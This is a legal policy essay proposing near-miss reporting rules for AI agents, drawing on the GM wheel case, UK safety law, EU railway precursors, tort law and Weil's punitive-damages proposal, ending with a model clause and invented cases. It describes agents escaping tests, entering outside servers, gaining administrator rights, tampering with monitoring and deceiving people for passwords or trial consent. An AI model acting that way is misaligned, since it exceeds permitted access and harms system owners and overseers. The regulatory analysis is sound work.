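American vehicle law lets the government act on the number of parts that have failed. General Motors (GM) fitted about 810,000 wheels of one type to its 1960 to 1965 model-year pickup trucks, and some collapsed. In 1970 the federal vehicle safety agency told GM to notify owners of a defect. GM refused and blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 wheel failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503, or about one in 540 wheels.

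In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Leventhal (1975) held for a federal appeals court that a part is defective if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. A significant number is any number that isn't trivial, and it normally won't be a large percentage of the parts made. Judges also consider how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, the government doesn't have to explain why it broke.

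The manufacturer may then prove that owners abused the part in ways it could not have foreseen. For example, GM did not have to expect anyone to load one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, about twice its rated weight. The court put this burden on the manufacturer because the government could hardly prove that no owner of a broken wheel had grossly overloaded the truck. The trial judge had not allowed GM this defence, so the appeals court sent the case back. GM then settled and recalled the wheels, according to a document published by the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group.

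The case is a good precedent for shifting the burden of proof, but it has limits. The investigation began in 1968 with a letter about an accident that caused an injury, although the legal test did not require one. The consequence was also mild at first, because until December 1974 the law required manufacturers to notify owners but not to repair the vehicles, as NHTSA explained in a letter to a member of the public. The government also had actual broken wheels, and in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, which had decided the earlier case, called a case built on circumstantial evidence of failure "starkly different".

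An AI regulator with logs showing an agent inside someone else's server is in a similar position to the government when it had the broken wheels as evidence. If the regulator has only users' complaints that an agent seemed untrustworthy, its case is closer to the one in 1988.

Nearly seven years passed between the letter and the appeal decision. In 1974 Congress authorised provisional notices to owners while a manufacturer contests a defect in court. A rule for AI needs something similar, because a developer may have replaced the model several times before a court decides whether it was dangerous.

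### Bacteria in a museum's cooling towers

Section 3 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes it a crime for employers to expose the public to health or safety risks when avoiding them is reasonably practicable. In November 1989 a minister told Parliament that the Science Museum in London faced a charge after an inspection of its water cooling plant (Hansard, 1989). Two cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. Nobody had caught it, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public.

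The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in March 1993. It held that "risk" means a possibility of danger and that a narrower reading would result in the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the act, according to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*.

Section 40 of the act makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The House of Lords confirmed in *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008) that prosecutors need to prove only a risk of injury arising from the state of affairs at work, and do not have to identify what the employer did wrong. The employer knows its own equipment, staff and budget, so it is usually better placed than prosecutors to explain why it did no more.

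The risk must still be substantial. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells its staff in *Evidential stage* to look for a material risk that is not "trivial or fanciful". The Court of Appeal applied a similar test when it overturned the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil had jumped from some playground steps, hurt his head and died of an infection he caught in hospital. Prosecutors had to prove a real risk instead of a hypothetical one, the Estates Gazette reports. The judges also noted that there had been no earlier accidents in the playground, according to a summary of *Regina v Porter*. The decision depended on the risk rather than the harm, as it did when the museum was convicted although nobody fell ill.

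A drafter who relied on British law to punish AI precursors would have to choose a risk that prosecutors could prove. It is easy to see how bacteria in a cooling tower can make a passer-by ill, but the path from an escaped agent to mass deaths has several uncertain steps, and a defendant would call it fanciful. Prosecutors could much more easily prove that the agent exposed the owner of a particular computer system to a risk of theft or damage. If the offence were based on that risk, a court would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

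### A list of precursors for Europe's railways

Annex I of the European Union's 2016 Railway Safety Directive requires countries to count specific precursors, whether or not an accident follows. These are broken rails, buckled or misaligned track, signalling failures that leave trains less protected, signals passed at danger, and broken wheels and axles on trains in service.

The annex also calls for each total to be divided by the distance that trains travelled. A railway with 20 broken rails in 10 million train-kilometres has a rate of 2 per million. One with 30 in 30 million has a rate of 1 per million, although it reports more breaks. Federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes lack this kind of denominator.

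Under the directive, counts of events such as broken rails go into national statistics, which authorities use to monitor safety. The directive does not fine a railway for a broken rail, so it is a precedent for compulsory measurement, not for punishment. The list works because railway engineers already agreed on what a broken rail is, and because rail technology changes slowly. AI developers have no comparable list, and a fixed one would soon be out of date. The most useful parts to copy are the physical definitions and the unit of exposure.

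### Near-misses in tort law

Tort law, which lets people sue for wrongs done to them, normally requires an injury. If a developer's agent gets into a hospital's computers and leaves without doing damage, the hospital may recover the cost of its investigation, but the patients who might have died would ordinarily have no claim for damages.

Even English law's unusually generous rule on asbestos requires actual illness. When several employers have exposed a worker to asbestos, doctors often can't tell whose dust caused the cancer. Each employer that negligently exposed the worker to a significant quantity is liable for the whole harm because it materially increased the risk, even without proof that its dust was the cause. But according to Lord Phillips's summary in a judgment published by the National Archives, the rule applies only when the worker contracts mesothelioma.

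There are some exceptions. Judges can sometimes forbid conduct that threatens imminent harm, and some American states let people exposed to a toxin recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill. Neither gives a company much reason to worry about a small chance of disaster.

Once somebody is hurt, earlier near-misses can show that the defendant knew of the danger. American courts generally admit evidence of earlier incidents for this purpose if they were similar enough. *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (Harrison, 2003), a criminal case, is an example of how such evidence is used. In May 2000 a fire door at the airport started to close on a passenger, and a protruding screw tore the skin from her finger. Work orders recorded four faults in the previous three months, at least two of them at the same set of doors. Both sides accepted that the records were relevant to whether the airport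 could reasonably have done more.

When near-misses are used this way, a company that keeps careful records of them is also collecting evidence that could be used against it. In the British Safety Council's *health and safety prosecutions recent cases provide some important lessons*, Chris Green tells companies that prosecutors can potentially refer to any previous accident or enforcement notice. If a law keeps near-miss records out of court, an injured person loses some of the best proof of what the company knew.

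### Weil's punitive damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to make tort law respond to near-misses. Weil starts from the problem that some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A developer that could cause $1 trillion of damage but has $50 billion of assets has little financial reason to care about the other $950 billion. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the developer would pay nothing.

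Weil therefore wants developers to pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into taking part and some fall ill. The victims can sue for their injuries. If the same kind of failure could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe in other circumstances, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that risk.

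In simplified form, the calculation divides the expected cost of the catastrophe among the lawsuits likely to arise. If releasing the system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost is $100 million. If the same failure is likely to produce five compensable cases, each court would add $20 million to the damages it awards.

A major advantage of this approach is that regulators don't have to know which precautions work. A developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to find out, and to spend money on those that most reduce the uninsurable risk. Victims also have an incentive to expose near-misses.

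But courts would need a number for the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the July breach could have caused $100 billion in harm. A jury that accepted the optimistic score of 1 in 20,000 would add $5 million, while one that accepted 3 in 100 would add $3 billion. A company can't plan around such a wide range, and its insurer can't set a premium for it. Fixed amounts for defined kinds of near-miss would be more predictable but less flexible than the proposal.

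American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. If each injured volunteer lost $200,000, an extra $20 million would be 100 times that. The Court has also considered potential harm, and in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) it upheld a $10 million punitive award in a case with $19,000 of actual damages. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include almost everyone an AI catastrophe might have killed.

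The proposal also depends on somebody suffering a modest injury first. If no smaller case preceded a catastrophe, a court could not award the damages beforehand, and a developer could settle the smaller cases privately. Weil's damages could supplement a reporting law but not replace it, because most of the precursors to the July breach injured nobody who could have sued.

### The price of an honest report

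The main objection to penalising precursors is that companies will stop reporting them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, because the two goals often require opposite designs. They suggest that a government with both goals may need several systems.

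A little algebra shows what a company has to gain by keeping quiet. Let *K* be the cost of reporting an event, including any fine, halt or bad publicity. Let *C* be the additional penalty for concealment and *d* the chance that the authorities find out anyway. Reporting costs *K*, and hiding costs *d* × (*K* + *C*) on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

*C* > *K* × (1 − *d*)/*d*.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed for concealment |
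|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 times the cost of reporting |
| 25% | More than 3 times |
| 50% | More than the cost of reporting |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks small by this test. If the authorities discovered one hidden event in ten, reporting an event would be cheaper than hiding it only if reporting cost the company less than about $111,000. Many companies will report anyway, out of conscience or fear for their reputation, but a drafter shouldn't depend on that.

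One response is to **penalise concealment instead of the event**. The trial judge in the GM case ordered the company to pay $100,000 for refusing to send the notices, not for making wheels that broke. Removing the fine for the event reduces *K*, but not to zero, because a halt also costs money. A penalty for concealment also needs a duty to keep logs and check them, or it will reward companies for not noticing events.

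Another response is to create **separate confidential channels**. Wei and Heim call NASA's system for pilots the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that doesn't regulate. They add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on the regulators, which is another reason to use an independent agency. But a database covering thousands of pilots can hide a person's identity much better than one covering five developers. A report that an agent broke out of a particular kind of test might reveal the company even without its name. A confidential channel is therefore more useful for employees than for companies, and the regulator would still need a compulsory report that names the company.

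**Detection by outsiders** raises *d* directly. A longer 2025 version of Wei and Heim's paper cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent.

A British case shows the value of an independent witness. In 1995 a couple smelled gas after a contractor installed their cooker. They called the emergency number, and a fitter from another company found the leak that day. Without them, only the contractor, which had missed the leak, could have reported it. Roch (1998), in *Nelson Group Services, R v*, records that a jury convicted the contractor on two counts, with a fine of £250 for each. The Court of Appeal later agreed that the regulation behind one count did not apply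 to employers.

Outsiders can report only what reaches them. Hugging Face noticed the July attack, but it could not have known in June that agents had taken over a service inside OpenAI's network. The authorities must rely on the developer's logs, its employees and occasional inspections to learn of such events. So the three responses work best together, and a law should require the least burdensome response to the events that only the developer can see.

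### A model clause

The clause below covers agents that get into other people's computer systems. It assumes the rest of the law defines "developer" and names an agency with technical staff.

1. *Event.* A reportable event occurs when a developer's AI agent enters an outside system without permission from whoever controls it, or defeats a safeguard that the developer relies on to keep agents out of such systems. An outside system is any computer system that the developer does not control. It makes no difference whether the agent was in a test, what it was trying to achieve, or whether anybody suffered harm.
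2. *Records and exposure.* The developer keeps logs of its agents' actions for two years and reviews every automatic alert within 24 hours. Each quarter it reports its number of events per million agent-hours, separately for tests, training, internal work and customers' use. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour with access to tools. Entries that exploit the same flaw within 30 days count as one event, and the developer states how many agents and systems they involved.
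3. *Severity.* In a Tier 1 event, the agent defeats a safeguard but enters no outside system. In a Tier 2 event, it enters one. An event is Tier 3 if the agent also gains administrator rights there, alters software that other people use, interferes with logs or monitoring, or continues its access for more than 24 hours.
4. *Deadline.* The developer notifies the agency within seven days of a Tier 1 event, 72 hours of a Tier 2 event and 24 hours of a Tier 3 event. For Tiers 2 and 3 it also notifies whoever controls the outside system. Time runs from when any employee or contractor learns the facts, or should have learned them by reviewing an alert, even if nobody has yet decided that the event is reportable.
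5. *Consequence.* The agency inspects a developer that has three Tier 1 events within a year. After a Tier 2 or Tier 3 event, the developer stops every activity that relies on the same safeguard. It may restart after a Tier 2 event once it has sent the agency evidence that it closed the agent's route and searched for others. After a Tier 3 event it must also wait for the agency's consent, which the agency gives or refuses, with reasons, within ten working days. The halt continues during any dispute.
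6. *Penalties and protection.* The agency may not fine a developer for an event that the developer reported on time. It may fine a developer that misses a deadline, falsifies or destroys a record, or restarts too early, up to the greater of $1 million and ten times the cost that the developer avoided. Nobody may punish an employee or outsider for reporting an event in good faith. People who suffer a loss keep their right to sue.
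7. *Review.* After two years the agency publishes the number of events in each tier, the share that outsiders reported first, and how often a Tier 1 event preceded a more serious one at the same developer. The clause expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

The clause shifts the burden of proof to the developer only when it wants to restart. The agency does not have to show that the activity is dangerous or that the developer was at fault. This avoids the NRC's requirement of a performance deficiency, which kept Sequoyah's generator failure out of its action matrix. The developer has to show that it looked for other routes, so fixing a single flaw, as OpenAI did before restarting its tests in July 2026, would not be enough.

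The deadline for Tier 1 is short because of the same case. OpenAI's staff handled the alert about its internal service on 27 June. California's 15-day deadline, counted from that date, would have expired on 12 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. A seven-day deadline would have expired on 4 July. The clause would also have applied to the events of late May. Anyone can write a rule that fits an event they already know about, which is one reason for the expiry date.

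The rule would miss an agent that took over a developer's own data centre without touching the safeguards around outside systems. A developer could also submit a superficial report to meet its duty to search for other routes, so the agency needs people who can recognise such a report.

### Three invented cases

Alder, a developer, is testing whether its agents can repair software. One agent finds a way onto the internet, logs in to a university's server with a password it found online, reads a list of files and leaves after 40 minutes. An Alder engineer reads the log at 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

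This is a Tier 2 event, so Alder must notify the agency and the university by ten o'clock on Friday. Alder stops the tests that rely on the same safeguard. Its engineers look for other routes and find a second flaw that no agent has used. They fix both flaws, send the agency their evidence and restart the tests after nine days, without a fine. Alder ran 2 million agent-hours of tests that quarter, so its rate is 0.5 events per million agent-hours, but one event is too few to compare it with other companies. Under California's current definition, Alder would probably have had nothing to report, because nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer.

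An engineer at Birch sees that an agent has entered a hosting company's server. She assumes the server is part of the test and closes the ticket. Five weeks later, the hosting company tells the agency that Birch's agents have had administrator rights on its machines for two days.

The second event is Tier 3, and Birch must stop the activity immediately. Birch also missed the deadline for the first event, because the engineer knew the agent had entered the server, even though she misunderstood whose server it was. A halt at that time would have cost Birch about $2 million, so the maximum fine is $20 million. If Birch had hidden the event, expecting a 10 percent chance of discovery, its average cost would have been $2.2 million, slightly more than the cost of reporting. The agency could fine Birch much less for an honest mistake, but Birch can't avoid the deadline by arguing that nobody senior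 had classified the event.

Cedar sells an agent that finds cheap plane tickets. Customers give the agent their own passwords for an airline's website, and it logs in to 400,000 accounts in a week. The airline's terms forbid automated access.

The clause handles this case badly. The airline controls the system and has not given permission, so every visit is an unauthorised entry. The visits count as one event because they have one cause, and the event is Tier 3 because it lasts more than 24 hours. Cedar must withdraw a popular product and wait for the agency's consent, although no safeguard failed and the agent did what its customers asked. An airline that dislikes price comparison could use the clause to block it.

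The obvious repair is to exempt access with a password that the account holder gave the agent for that purpose, but this could create a loophole. An agent could pose as the airline's technical support and persuade an employee to give it a password "for maintenance". That is far more worrying than Alder's case, and Cedar's lawyers could argue that the exemption covers it. Excluding passwords obtained by deception from the exemption would close the loophole, but then the agency would have to prove deception, which is what makes California's definition so hard to apply.

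A better fix is to let the agency exempt a type of product in advance, after checking how it gets its passwords and what it can do with them. Cedar could then sell its agent, while an agent that tricked an employee would still be covered. The drawback is that companies with harmless new products would have to wait, and if the agency took a year to decide, they would have good reason to lobby against renewing the clause.
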